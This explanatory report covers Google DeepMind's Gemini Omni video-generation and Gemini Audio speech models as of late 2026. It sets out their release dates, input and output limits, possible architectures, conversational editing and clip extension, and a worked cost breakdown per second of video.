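# Gemini Omni and Gemini Audio: Google DeepMind's video and audio models as of late 2026

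## What Google released, and when

Gemini Omni and Gemini Audio are families of generative AI models from Google DeepMind. Omni models generate short videos with sound and edit existing ones, using instructions in ordinary language and pictures, clips or recordings the user supplies. In the Audio family, Live models hold spoken conversations, Live Translate models translate speech while the speaker is still talking, text-to-speech (TTS) models read text aloud, and Transcribe models turn speech into text.

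Both families grew out of Gemini, the general-purpose models behind Google's chatbot of the same name. A model is a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Google calls Gemini "natively multimodal", which means that a single model takes in several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound, rather than relying on a chain of separate programs, such as one that turns speech into text and another that answers the text. Bapna and Sainath wrote in *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* (2025) that Google built Gemini to be multimodal from the start. Google made the same point nearly a year later in *Introducing Gemini Omni*, presenting video as the next step and arguing that Omni could draw on Gemini's knowledge of history, science and culture.

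### Relatives: Nano Banana, Veo, Genie and Lyria

Google has several other models that make media, and their names are easy to confuse. Google DeepMind's website lists Omni, Audio and Nano Banana next to Gemini, and lists Veo, Lyria and Genie under "specialized models".

Nano Banana, Google's line of image models, is Omni's closest relative. The name began as a placeholder for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which Google released in August 2025, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*. Google DeepMind tells users to think of Omni as "like Nano Banana, but for video". In both, the user asks for one change at a time, and each edit builds on the one before. In *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash*, Google suggested that developers make a still image with the first model and animate it with the second.

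Google's Veo models also generate video with sound, but Google has not merged them into Omni. On 30 June 2026, the day Omni opened to outside developers, Google was due to shut down Veo 2 and Veo 3 on one of its developer services, and it directed their users to Veo 3.1 rather than Omni. On 11 November, Google Cloud announced a new feature for Veo customers in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google advertises editing by conversation and the link to Gemini's general knowledge as Omni's distinctive features.

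Genie generates worlds that a user can move through. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced the current version on 27 October. It streams video and sound in real time while the user steers with the keyboard or types in new events, whereas Omni returns a finished clip. Google had already paired Genie with its Street View photographs in the spring, as an experiment in simulating real places. *The latest AI news we announced in May 2026* (Google, 2026) listed that experiment beside Omni.

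Lyria 3.5, the music model Google released on 3 September, produces full-length songs from a text description or an image. The Gemini Audio family is almost entirely for speech.

All of these models divide their data into tokens, small units of text, sound or video, and Google often bills by the token. For Genie 4, Google charges $17.50 per million tokens of video, or about ten cents a second, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices to developers. A second of Genie video is therefore roughly 5,700 tokens.

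### From the I/O conference to December

Google presented Gemini Omni Flash on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. ("Flash" is Google's label for its faster, cheaper models.) Paying subscribers got it in the Gemini app and in Google Flow, a studio for making videos, and Google promised to release it free that week to users of YouTube Shorts and the YouTube Create app. Google called Flash the first model in the Omni family, which suggested that others would follow. By early December, Google had announced only newer versions of Flash in its developer notices.

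In May, Google promised developers access to Omni "in the coming weeks" through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model and receive the results. Omni became available through the Gemini API six weeks later, on 30 June, according to Google's release notes. The Gemini API is one of two main routes for paying developers. The other is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which Google Cloud runs for companies.

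On 30 June 2026, developers got a preview, a version that customers can try while Google is still changing it and that Google may withdraw. General availability (GA) means that Google considers the model stable enough for customers to build products on. Google warned that the preview's API would accept short reference videos that the model did not yet process correctly. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* also gave the model a retirement date of 30 June 2027.

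These labels depend on the sales channel as well as the model. Google declared Omni 1.1 Flash generally available in the Gemini API on 27 August, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists the same model, with the same date, at the "Preview" launch stage. The 3.8 text-to-speech models also became generally available on different dates, 22 September in the Gemini API and 26 October on Google Cloud.

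Google released Gemini Audio piece by piece. By June 2025, when Bapna and Sainath wrote about spoken dialogue in Gemini 2.5, Google was already using its audio models in Audio Overviews, the spoken summaries in its research tool NotebookLM. That December, Xu and Sainath announced a better model for live voice agents in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, a post that carried a "Gemini Audio" logo. Google previewed a new Live model on 26 March 2026 and a new text-to-speech model on 15 April. Gemini 3.5 Live Translate followed in June, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in June 2026* (2026).

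The table lists the main releases from May onwards. Where the Gemini API and Google Cloud release dates differ, it gives the Gemini API date.

| Date (2026) | Release | What it does | Stage at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Gemini Omni Flash | Generates and edits video | Gemini app, Google Flow, YouTube |
| 30 June | Gemini Omni Flash for developers | The same, through an API | Preview |
| 26 August | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and 3.5 Transcribe Live | Turn recorded or live speech into text | General availability |
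| 27 August | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Adds, among other things, continuations of existing clips | General availability (preview on Google Cloud) |
| 15 September | Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Hold spoken conversations, the second with more reasoning in the background | General availability |
| 22 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | Read text aloud | General availability |
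| 5 November | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Makes longer clips at a lower price | General availability |
| 2 December | Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate | Hold spoken conversations; translate live speech | Gemini 4 Live in preview for developers; Live Translate open through the same API |

The version numbers do not reliably show how new a model is. Omni has its own numbering, starting from one. The Audio models are numbered after Gemini generations but lag behind them. Google had already released Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 when 3.5 Transcribe came out, as Android Authority noted in *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026). Despite its lower number, Transcribe was Google's newest speech recognition model, replacing the older Chirp 3.

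Google also replaces versions quickly. It set 3 December, fourteen weeks after it released Omni 1.1 Flash, as the date when it would start answering requests for that model with Omni 1.2 Flash. Readers of a "Gemini Omni" test therefore need to know which version the testers used, because a result from July is for a model that Google has since replaced twice.

For many releases, Google also publishes a model card, a short document on a model's inputs, training, limits and safety tests. It published one for Omni Flash when the model opened to developers in June, and another with Gemini 4 Live in December.

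### The two product pages

Google DeepMind keeps a product page for each family. Both pages were online by 30 June 2026, when Google was already sending developers to the Omni page for benchmark results. DeepMind revises the pages as the models change. The Audio page now includes 3.5 Transcribe and 3.8 Flash TTS, which were released after the page went online.

In November the description of Omni was "Create anything from anything", starting with video. At the launch in May, Google had said that Omni would support other kinds of output, such as images and audio, "in time". When Omni 1.2 Flash arrived nearly six months later, the output was still essentially video. Google Cloud described a model that takes in text, images and video and generates text and video with synchronised sound.

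On its Audio page, Google DeepMind advertises "intuitive inputs, natural expressiveness, and the ability to take action". Taking action here means operating other software during a conversation, so that a voice agent can, for example, look up a customer's order or arrange a booking.

### What else Google announced in early November

For these two families the main event of November was Omni 1.2 Flash, which Nangia introduced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) on the 5th. It came in the middle of a crowded fortnight. Between 2 and 13 November Google also made these announcements about Gemini:

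- **2 November.** Google announced the retirement of two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and said that from 1 December it would send requests for them to newer ones.
- **4 November.** The 3.8 text-to-speech models gained voice remixing, which makes a new synthetic voice out of an existing one according to a written description. Google Cloud offered the same feature in preview on 13 November.
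- **5 November.** Alongside Omni 1.2 Flash, the Gemini API began to accept more kinds of office files, including old PowerPoint presentations.
- **6 November.** Google closed the preview of Gemini Embedding 2, which converts text and media into lists of numbers for use in search, and moved its users to the finished version.
- **10 November.** Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for long and difficult reasoning and coding tasks. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, offered it to developers, companies, scientists and consumers. The same day brought Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called Google's most capable "vision-language-action" model, meaning one that connects what a robot sees and is told to what it does.
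- **11 November.** Gemini Decision 1 followed, a model that answers yes-or-no questions, sorts material into categories or grades it against a rubric, without writing any text.
- **12 November.** Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster and cheaper model for everyday coding.

Voice remixing is the only item on this list that belongs to Gemini Audio, and Google added it to models it had released in September. Google's next addition to the family came on 17 November, when it gave the existing 3.5 Transcribe model the ability to edit and reformat text in response to spoken instructions.

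The Gemini 4 releases began before the fortnight and continued after it. Google released the first model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October. Gemini 4 Neon, which Kavukcuoglu announced in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), followed on 18 November, and Google places it between Carbon and Hydrogen in strength and speed. Google's recap, *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026), appeared on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) took its count of three from that recap, which covered Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Google is already phasing out Argon, having announced on 1 December that it would redirect Argon requests to Carbon from 15 December.

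Google sells all four for reasoning, coding and analysis, and none of them replaces Omni. Gemini Audio moved to the Gemini 4 name on 2 December, when Li and Crew (2026) announced two models in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. The new models have much shorter delays before the first sound of a reply or a translation. Google began adding them to the Gemini app, Search, Translate and Meet. It also plans to build both into smart glasses that go on sale on 10 December, according to the copy of the announcement in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*.

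## How Gemini Omni turns text, images and video into a clip

A request to Gemini Omni starts with a written instruction, called a prompt, and any files the user attaches. At the launch in May, Google published an example prompt for a video of the alphabet in which an unusual item for each letter sits on a table, such as a capybara for C or a lava lamp for L. A slip of paper in the bottom left corner must show the letter in black marker. Only one item and one slip may appear at a time, calm music must play throughout, and the last frame must be a slip that reads "THE END".

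The prompt also sets a pace of roughly 9 frames per item at 24 frames a second, so each item is on screen for about three-eighths of a second. The 26 items take about 234 frames, or 9.75 seconds, which leaves about six frames of a ten-second clip for the closing slip. Before version 1.2, Omni could generate at most ten seconds at once, so whoever wrote the prompt probably fitted it to that limit.

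The prompt includes only three of the 26 items. Omni has to supply the other 23, match each to its letter, render legible text, keep to the rhythm and generate the music.

### What a user can attach

The alphabet prompt needs no attachments, but many requests include what Google calls references, which are images, clips or sounds that fix a character, style, motion or voice. Google advertised all of these for its consumer apps in May, but at first the only sounds users could supply were voice references. Google promised other kinds of audio "soon". A demonstration prompt in the May post synchronised a scene to the beat of an uploaded music file, which the first users could not yet do. By early July, *Gemini Omni is 'like Nano Banana for video'* (Snyder, 2026) was describing how to make videos on a Pixel phone from any mix of text, images, audio and video.

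Developers have had fewer options. Google Cloud marked audio "Not supported" for both the first API version and Omni 1.1 Flash. When Omni opened to developers, Google Cloud listed five features that would follow soon: audio references, video references, a fixed last frame, scene continuations and higher resolutions. Four of the five were in the Gemini API by the autumn, but Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, the developer guide to version 1.1, still listed audio uploads as unsupported.

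A developer cannot get around this by uploading a video with sound, because Omni 1.1 ignores the audio in a video reference. A short clip of a person talking can give the new video that person's appearance but not their voice.

The fullest public description of version 1.2 is TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, a software directory entry that draws on Google's own pages. It lists text, images and video as inputs, again without audio.

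| Where | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Voice references only |
| Omni Flash in the API, June | Up to ten | Yes, with proper support for references to follow | No |
| Omni 1.1 Flash in the API, August | Up to ten | A clip of up to 10 seconds to edit or extend, or up to three references of 3 seconds each | No |
| Omni 1.2 Flash in the API, November | Up to six as references | Up to 15 seconds | None listed |

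The missing audio input seems to be Google's choice about access rather than a limit of the model. Google lists audio files among the inputs in the model's documentation, and consumers have been able to use them. Google has not explained the difference.

The drop from ten images to six in the table may not be a real reduction, because the two numbers may measure different things. Google Cloud's ten is the maximum number of images per prompt, while TrustList's six refers to images that keep a character or subject consistent. Google's figures for the total size of a request conflict. For Omni 1.1, Google Cloud allows 131,072 tokens of input, while *Gemini Omni Flash*, the model's page in the Gemini API documentation, gives a context window of 1,048,576 tokens.

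An attached file can serve several purposes, and confusing them spoils the result. A photograph of a woman might be the opening frame, the closing frame or only a guide to what she looks like. Users can describe the file's purpose in words. In one example from Google's guide, the developer uploads a drawing of a fish leaping out of water and asks for realistic footage that follows the drawing's movement without showing the drawing. For more complicated requests, developers can use tags in the prompt to assign each file a role. If they tag the same image as both first and last frame, the clip loops.

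The user can also set the timing, either by writing that a woman enters after three seconds, for example, or by dividing the clip into time ranges and describing each one. Omni cuts between a few shots by default, so anyone who wants a single continuous take has to ask for it. Google has evaluated prompts only in English.

### What comes back

Omni returns an MP4 video with sound at 24 frames a second. The video is horizontal unless the user asks for a vertical one, and the standard size is 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels). Omni 1.1 made clips of 3 to 10 seconds. With version 1.2, the user can choose any whole number of seconds from 3 to 15 (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

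Access to the longer clips depends on the app. In the Gemini app, Google at first limited them to Google AI Ultra subscribers. Google offered 15-second generation at no extra cost in Google Vids, its video tool for work. Free users of Flow also got the new model, though Oberoi could not find out whether they got all of its features.

Clips include sound by default. The model tries to supply a suitable soundtrack, and Google advises users in the guide to describe any music they want, as the alphabet prompt does with "calm smooth music". A prompt can also rule out dialogue or extra sound effects.

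Google Cloud lists text as a second kind of output, while the Gemini API page for the same version lists only video. Google's sample API response for version 1.1 may explain the mismatch. It records three steps: the user's input, a "thought" that contains text, and the finished video. The model can therefore produce some written reasoning between the prompt and the clip. It might draw up the list of 26 items for the alphabet video in that step, although Google does not explain what the step contains.

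Google's filters check the prompt before generation and the video afterwards, and every clip carries an invisible watermark.

### What Google discloses about the model

Google DeepMind's four-page *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026) is the main public account of how Omni works internally. Its one sentence on the architecture describes Omni Flash as a transformer with native support for text, vision, video and audio inputs. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, represents its input as a sequence of pieces and repeatedly updates each piece using information from the others. This suits it to mixed inputs, because once a program has turned a photograph, a sentence and a sound into pieces of the same form, one network can relate them to each other.

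Google trained the model on audio, video, images and text. It captioned the audio and video at several levels of detail, so a single clip might have both "a dog on a beach" and a paragraph about the breed, the light and the camera movement. Google does not state the purpose, but users write both short and long prompts, and a model trained only on long captions might handle short prompts badly. Google DeepMind also used varied synthetic captions, which are written by software, to help the model represent a wider range of concepts.

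Google then filtered the training videos for safety, quality and compliance, and removed duplicates "semantically". Ordinary deduplication finds identical files, while semantic deduplication compares what clips show, so it can also catch the same scene in another format or with a different crop. Popular clips would otherwise appear many times in the training data, making a model more likely to reproduce them.

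The rest of the technical description concerns equipment. Google trained Omni on its own TPU chips with its own software, JAX and ML Pathways.

The May card leaves out most of what an engineer would need to rebuild or even classify the system. It does not give the number of parameters (the numbers that a network learns), the amount of data or the computing power used. It also does not name the sources of the videos, which matters for the copyright disputes around such models. Above all, it does not explain how the network produces frames. The newsletter writer karozieminski also noted, in *Gemini Omni Flash*, that Google had not published a full breakdown of the architecture. Google has since issued newer cards for Omni Flash, on 27 August, and version 1.2, on 5 November, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

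### Two ways to generate video

Published research describes two main methods for the step that the May card leaves out. Both begin with compression, because raw video contains so much data. One second at 720p and 24 frames contains about 22 million pixels, and each pixel needs three numbers for its colour. But neighbouring pixels and successive frames are mostly alike, so a trained network called an encoder can compress the video into a much smaller grid of numbers. Both methods do the heavy computation of generation on this smaller grid, and a matching decoder then turns the result into pixels.

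**Diffusion** starts from noise and removes it. During training, a program takes the compressed form of a real video, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε

Here t sets the noise level. As t grows, aₜ shrinks and bₜ rises until only noise remains. The network receives the noisy version, t and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to minimize the squared error of that estimate.

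To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise, and the network removes a little of it at a time, often over dozens of rounds. The decoder then turns the result into pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2022) showed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* how much computing power the compressed grid saves for still images. The same method works for video once the grid has a time dimension.

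In the usual version, the model generates all frames together. Frame 200 can influence frame 10 while both are still rough, which helps a character keep the same face throughout. The drawbacks are that the model must process the entire clip repeatedly and that the clip's length must be set in advance.

**Token prediction** treats video like a language. A tokenizer compresses the clip and then replaces each small region of the grid with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. The clip becomes a sequence of whole numbers, z₁ to zₙ, and a transformer learns to predict each one from those before it:

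p(z₁, …, zₙ | prompt) = p(z₁ | prompt) × p(z₂ | z₁, prompt) × … × p(zₙ | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁, prompt)

Chatbots write in the same way, one token after another. *VideoPoet* (Kondratyuk, Yu and colleagues, 2023), from Google, applied this principle to video generation. Its tokenizer turned 17 frames, each 128 pixels square, into 1,280 tokens drawn from a codebook of about 262,000 entries.

With this method, the model continues a clip by predicting more tokens, and text, pictures and sound can share one sequence. But the model cannot correct a token it has already produced. If the capybara in the alphabet video came out with five legs, the next frames would build on the mistake. Generating a long sequence one token at a time is also slow, so some researchers train models to fill in many positions at once.

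Such hybrids make the two methods harder to distinguish, and Google has built one for text. In the talk *Text Diffusion*, O'Donoghue (2026) described Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that starts from a corrupted sequence of tokens and repairs all of it over several rounds. AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software engineers, reported in its write-up of the talk that the model branched from the architecture of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and that its preview reached about 100,000 people.

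### How language steers the picture and the sound

A video generator needs some way of turning the prompt into images, and a language model can help at several points. The simplest is to use it as a reader. The language model converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and the video network consults them at every step. Diffusion systems often strengthen the effect with a technique called classifier-free guidance. The network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and another without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

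estimate = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

A value of w above 1 pushes the video closer to the prompt, usually at some cost in variety.

A language model can also act as a planner, rewriting a short request as a detailed description before the video network starts work. This helps with the alphabet video because a language model can easily name an unusual object beginning with Q, which would be hard for a network that has learned only how things look. The language model can then specify when each item should appear.

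The most closely integrated design uses the same network to read the prompt and generate the video. In a token model such as VideoPoet, the words of the prompt start the sequence and the video tokens continue it. A diffusion model can also share a network with a language model. In *Transfusion*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer to predict text token by token and to generate images by removing noise.

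Sound can be generated after the picture or together with it. In the first approach, a separate model takes the finished silent clip and produces matching audio. This works well for footsteps and slamming doors, but the picture cannot be adjusted to the sound, which is a problem if dancers have to follow a beat. Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Veo 3 describes how the older Veo family generates both together. One encoder compresses the video, another compresses the audio, and a single diffusion process removes noise from both at once. At each step the network has access to both the half-finished picture and sound, so lip movements can match speech. A token model can get much the same benefit by placing audio and video tokens in the same sequence.

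### Which method Omni uses

Google has not said in the May card or its developer guides whether Omni uses diffusion, token prediction or a mixture, or how Omni coordinates sound and picture. The documents contain only weak clues.

The word "transformer" does not show which method Omni uses, since both can run on one, as Veo 3 and VideoPoet do. Google's token counts for video seem more promising as evidence. TrustList reports 5,792 output tokens for each second of 720p video, so ten seconds take 57,920, exactly the maximum output that Google Cloud lists for Omni 1.1. One would expect this match if the model generated a clip token by token and stopped at its limit.

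Version 1.2 does not fit this pattern. At the same rate, a 15-second clip comes to 86,880 tokens, but TrustList gives the output limit as 65,536. The billed tokens therefore cannot simply be the tokens that count towards the limit. They may be little more than a unit of price, which a company could just as easily use for a diffusion model.

Google Cloud also lists "temperature" and "top-p" settings for Omni 1.1. These control how much randomness a model uses when picking its next token, and they are standard in models that work token by token. But Google's Gemini API guide lists both as unsupported for the same model. Even where they work, they might affect only the text that Omni writes.

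In the model card, by contrast, Google DeepMind describes Omni as combining "Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". Google's best-known video model, Veo, uses diffusion. A Gemini model that interprets the input and plans the clip, joined to a diffusion process that generates the video, would fit both this description and the "thought" step in the API. This is probably the best guess, but the phrase comes from a product summary, and it would also fit a single network trained using lessons from both model families.

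### "Anything from anything"

In its slogan, Google makes promises about both Omni's inputs and its outputs. The consumer apps come fairly close on inputs, accepting text, images, video and at least some audio. In the API, Google had still not listed audio as an input in November, five months after Google Cloud promised audio references "soon".

Omni still outputs only video. Peters (2026) observed in *Gemini Omni is a new family of AI models* at the launch that it made only videos for now. Google promised image and audio output for later, but version 1.2, the newest in early December, still had neither. The May model card had suggested that image output was fairly close, since Google DeepMind listed image generation there among the abilities whose test results it would publish when developers got access. But in late November, the results that Google DeepMind advertised on the product page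 covered only editing and making video from text, from an image and from references. A user can save a single frame or extract the sound, but only after generating at least three seconds of video.

Google meanwhile kept improving separate models for jobs that Omni might one day take over. Google DeepMind updated its model cards for the music model Lyria 3.5 in July, the Gemini 3.8 speech models in September and the image model Nano Banana 2.1 in October. This is consistent with what Google's image team told the investment firm Sequoia Capital. According to Sequoia's summary, *How Google's Nano Banana Achieved Breakthrough Character Consistency*, the long-term goal is one model that turns any input into any output, and specialised releases such as Veo and Nano Banana are steps towards it. The summary also suggests that image models are usually six to twelve months ahead of other media because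 single frames are cheaper to train on and generate, though Google started Omni with video, which is more expensive.

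## Editing, extending and upscaling a clip, and what it costs

Omni users can edit a finished clip by describing only the change they want. In an example from Google's developer guide, a developer sends the prompt "A woman playing violin outdoors", and the Gemini API returns a clip and an ID for that exchange. The developer then sends the ID back with the instruction "Make the violin invisible." Omni returns a second clip, which should show the same woman making the same movements without the instrument.

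### Editing by conversation

The Interactions API, which Google launched in December 2025 as a common interface to its models and agents, links the two requests. Google stores the conversation history and the generated video, and the ID identifies which stored exchange to continue, so the developer does not have to upload the clip again or explain which violin the instruction refers to. Developers can turn storage off to get faster responses, but they then can't edit the clip in a later turn.

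Google's example stops after two turns, but other sample instructions in its guide could continue it. A third request, carrying the ID of the second exchange, might be "Change the lighting to be more dramatic", and a fourth might be "Put a fashionable hat on this person". Each time, Omni works from the latest clip and returns a complete new one. Anything the instruction doesn't mention, such as the woman's face, her clothes or the background, should stay the same. Because each exchange has its own ID, a developer who dislikes the hat should be able to go back to the third clip and try a different edit.

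Short instructions work best. Google warns that long descriptions can cause unwanted changes, and it shortens several in its guide. One long prompt describes a small black cat that runs in from the right, jumps onto a man's lap and gets its head stroked while he looks down. Google replaces it with "Add a cat that jumps onto his lap, he begins to pet it", followed by "Keep everything else the same." Google recommends that last sentence whenever the user wants to change only one thing.

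Omni can also edit footage the user filmed. In another of Google's examples, a person touches a mirror, and the prompt is to make the glass ripple like liquid and turn the person's arm into mirror.

Google had already offered turn-by-turn editing to developers with the first preview in June, although Oberoi presented it as an advance of version 1.2. The new version allows longer clips. 杨 (2026) explains in *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布*, a Chinese news report that relays much of Google's announcement, that users can now edit a full 15-second clip this way. They can swap a product or background, alter the light or weather, or change the shape of the picture. An advertiser could turn one clip into several versions for different audiences.

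### Why small errors build up

Each edit can also change something by accident. For example, Omni might slightly alter the violinist's nose while adjusting the lighting. The next edit starts from the altered clip, so the model is now supposed to preserve the wrong nose. Unless the user notices and returns to an earlier version, the error stays, and later edits can add to it.

If each edit has the same independent probability p of leaving a particular detail intact, the detail survives n edits with probability pⁿ. With an illustrative p of 95%, the chance is 77% after five edits and 60% after ten. A clip contains many such details, so the chance that all of them survive is lower. Fine texture can also fade, as it does in a photocopy of a photocopy, if the system decodes each clip into pixels and compresses it again for the next edit. Google has not disclosed whether Omni does this.

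Build Fast with AI, a website about AI tools, put the original model's practical limit at three edits in a row, after which the system might start to lose context. The site attributed the limit to how Google had deployed the model and expected it to rise. The long list of limitations in Google's guide to version 1.1 does not include this one. Pletor, which offers Omni through its own platform, warned that the original model could also fail to keep a character's appearance consistent when the scene changed or the camera panned.

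Google says version 1.2 has "less visual drift or morphing" from the first frame to the last, but TrustList found no independent test of the new version when it compiled its entry. Users can reduce the risk of drift by specifying the main features of a scene in the first prompt and checking each clip before they edit it again.

### Controlling frames and subjects

Version 1.1 added new creative controls (Nangia and Fortin, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*). One of them is interpolation, in which the user supplies the first and last frames as still images and describes how the scene should get from one to the other. In Google's example, a green forest at sunrise becomes a snowy forest under a starry sky. Interpolation suits an advertisement that has to end with the product in a particular position. According to TrustList, interpolated clips in version 1.2 can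 still last only 3 to 10 seconds, although ordinary ones can last 15.

Unlike a still image, a video reference gives the model several views of the same person or object. Google recommends it mainly for likenesses. Developers using version 1.1 could attach up to three reference clips, each up to three seconds long, and combine them with images. For example, one of Google's sample prompts uses a video of a woman and a photograph of a violin to generate a clip of her playing it.

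The sources disagree about the length limit for reference clips in version 1.2. 杨 gives three seconds, while Pletor gives 15 seconds for each of three clips. Pletor may have confused reference clips with clips for editing, which can last 15 seconds. Pletor also puts the limit on reference images at ten, so TrustList's figure of six probably does not mean that Google lowered it. 杨 mentions sound cues as another way to guide the new model but does not name the products that accept them.

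Omni can therefore edit, imitate or continue an uploaded clip, and it infers which to do from the prompt. Developers can also set this explicitly, but Google advises them to do so only when the prompt alone fails, because the setting restricts what the model can do.

### Extending a clip

To get a video longer than Omni makes from one request, the user asks it to continue a clip, with a prompt as short as "Continue the scene". Omni then adds 3 to 10 seconds at the end. It cannot add footage at the beginning or in the middle.

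Omni uses the last ten seconds of the existing clip as context for the continuation, so that movement, characters and sound carry on smoothly. It also alters some of the clip's final frames to hide the join, so an ending the user had approved may change slightly. Times in the prompt count from the start of the new part. If the user extends a ten-second clip and asks for a cut after two seconds, the cut comes twelve seconds into the combined video.

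The maximum length of a sequence seems to have fallen, even though single clips got longer. Google's limit for version 1.1 was 40 seconds, made up of one ten-second clip and three ten-second extensions. TrustList gives a total of 30 seconds for version 1.2, which a user could reach with a 15-second clip and extensions of ten and five seconds. If that is right, apps that made 40-second sequences lost ten seconds when Google automatically switched them from version 1.1 to 1.2 on 3 December.

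The ten-second context also limits consistency. When Omni made the last ten seconds of a 40-second video, the context covered only seconds 20 to 30. If the violinist's scarf had appeared only in the opening shot, the model would have had no picture of it to copy. Google recommends attaching reference images or clips during an extension to keep the result accurate and to introduce new characters. It also makes sense to finish editing before extending, because a mistake in the last ten seconds becomes part of the context for what follows.

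### Drafts and upscaling

Omni generates video at 360p and 720p. Version 1.1 also offered 1080p and 4K through upscaling, in which software enlarges a smaller picture and fills in the missing detail. TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* listed this reliance on upscaling among the model's main limitations. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so most of the fine detail in the enlarged picture is estimated. Upscaling can sharpen the picture but cannot correct errors in it, such as a violin with five strings.

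The smallest size, 360p, is for drafts and has a quarter of the pixels of 720p. According to the hosting company Atlas Cloud, Google said version 1.1's 360p previews cost a third of the standard price and generate up to 60% faster. Atlas Cloud planned a five-second café advertisement with three tests at 360p and one final version in 4K.

In the guide to version 1.1, Google describes resolution only as a setting on a request. This makes low-resolution drafts less useful, because repeating a 360p draft's prompt at a higher resolution may produce a different video. For version 1.2, Pletor lists a separate upscaler that takes a finished clip of up to 15 seconds. It can enlarge a 720p clip to 1080p or 4K, but a 360p clip must be upscaled to 720p before it can be upscaled to 4K. Google now recommends making a draft at 360p or 720p, correcting it by editing, and upscaling only the final version.

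### From the original to version 1.2

The table shows what developers could do with each version.

| | Original, June | 1.1, August | 1.2, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single generation | 3–10 seconds | 3–10 seconds | 3–15 seconds |
| Fixed frames | First only | First and last | First and last, for clips of up to 10 seconds |
| Extended sequence | Not available | Up to 40 seconds | Up to 30 seconds, according to TrustList |
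| Resolution | 720p | 360p and 720p; 1080p and 4K by upscaling | The same, plus a separate upscaler |
| Price per second at 720p | About $0.10 | About $0.10 | About $0.07 |

Users of version 1.2 can set the length in one-second steps. GMI Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash API Usage Guide* describes the same steps for the original model, from 3 to 10 seconds.

Google also says that speech should sound more natural and match the speakers' lips more closely, and that users get more control over scenes with several speakers. It says faces, clothes, lettering on packaging and brand colours should stay the same from different camera angles. It also promises smoother long camera movements, such as a flight through a building or a circle around a subject, with fewer unwanted cuts.

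### What a clip costs

Google bills Omni's video by the token. For version 1.2 it charges $12 per million tokens of video and counts 5,792 tokens for each second at 720p, according to TrustList, which took its figures from Google's price list:

5,792 × $12 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0695 per second

Google rounds the price per second to $0.07. A 15-second clip costs $1.05 at the rounded price, or $1.04 by the exact token count. *Gemini Omni Flash pricing* (Kira, 2026) reported in July that the original model cost $17.50 per million tokens at the same number of tokens per second, which comes to $0.101 a second. The new price is 31% lower, close to the 30% Google advertises, and a 15-second clip now costs about as much as a ten-second clip did.

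The other resolutions cost $0.023 a second at 360p, $0.104 at 1080p and $0.209 at 4K. A 4K clip costs three times as much as a 720p clip and nine times as much as a 360p draft.

A finished video costs much more than a single clip, because the user also pays for the versions that lead up to it. Take a 15-second advertisement for which the user tries four ideas at 360p, makes the best one again at 720p, edits it three times and upscales the result to 4K:

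| Step | Seconds of video | Price per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four drafts at 360p | 60 | $0.023 | $1.38 |
| One clip at 720p | 15 | $0.07 | $1.05 |
| Three edits at 720p | 45 | $0.07 | $3.15 |
| One upscale to 4K | 15 | $0.209 | $3.14 |
| **Total** | **135** | | **$8.72** |

The total works out to about $0.58 per second of the finished advertisement, more than eight times the listed 720p price. This assumes that Google charges the same for an edit as for a new clip, which seems likely because every edit produces a complete video. It also applies the full 4K rate to the upscale. If Google charges only the difference between 720p and 4K for a clip the user has already paid for, the total falls by about a dollar. Choosing 1080p instead of 4K lowers the total to $7.14. Making the four drafts at 720p would add $2.82.

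Google charges $1.50 per million input tokens and accepts at most 131,072 per request, so input adds less than $0.20 to the price of any request. Text output costs $9 per million tokens, or less than a cent per thousand.

An extended sequence should cost the same per second as a single clip if Google bills only the added footage. On that assumption, 30 seconds at 720p would cost $2.10 with version 1.2, and 40 seconds would cost about $4.05 with version 1.1.

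### Do the token figures add up?

The token prices agree with the prices per second, but the token limits do not. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price comparison site ModelIndex.ai, lists an output limit of 65,536 tokens for version 1.2, the same as TrustList. That is enough for only 11.3 seconds of video at 720p.

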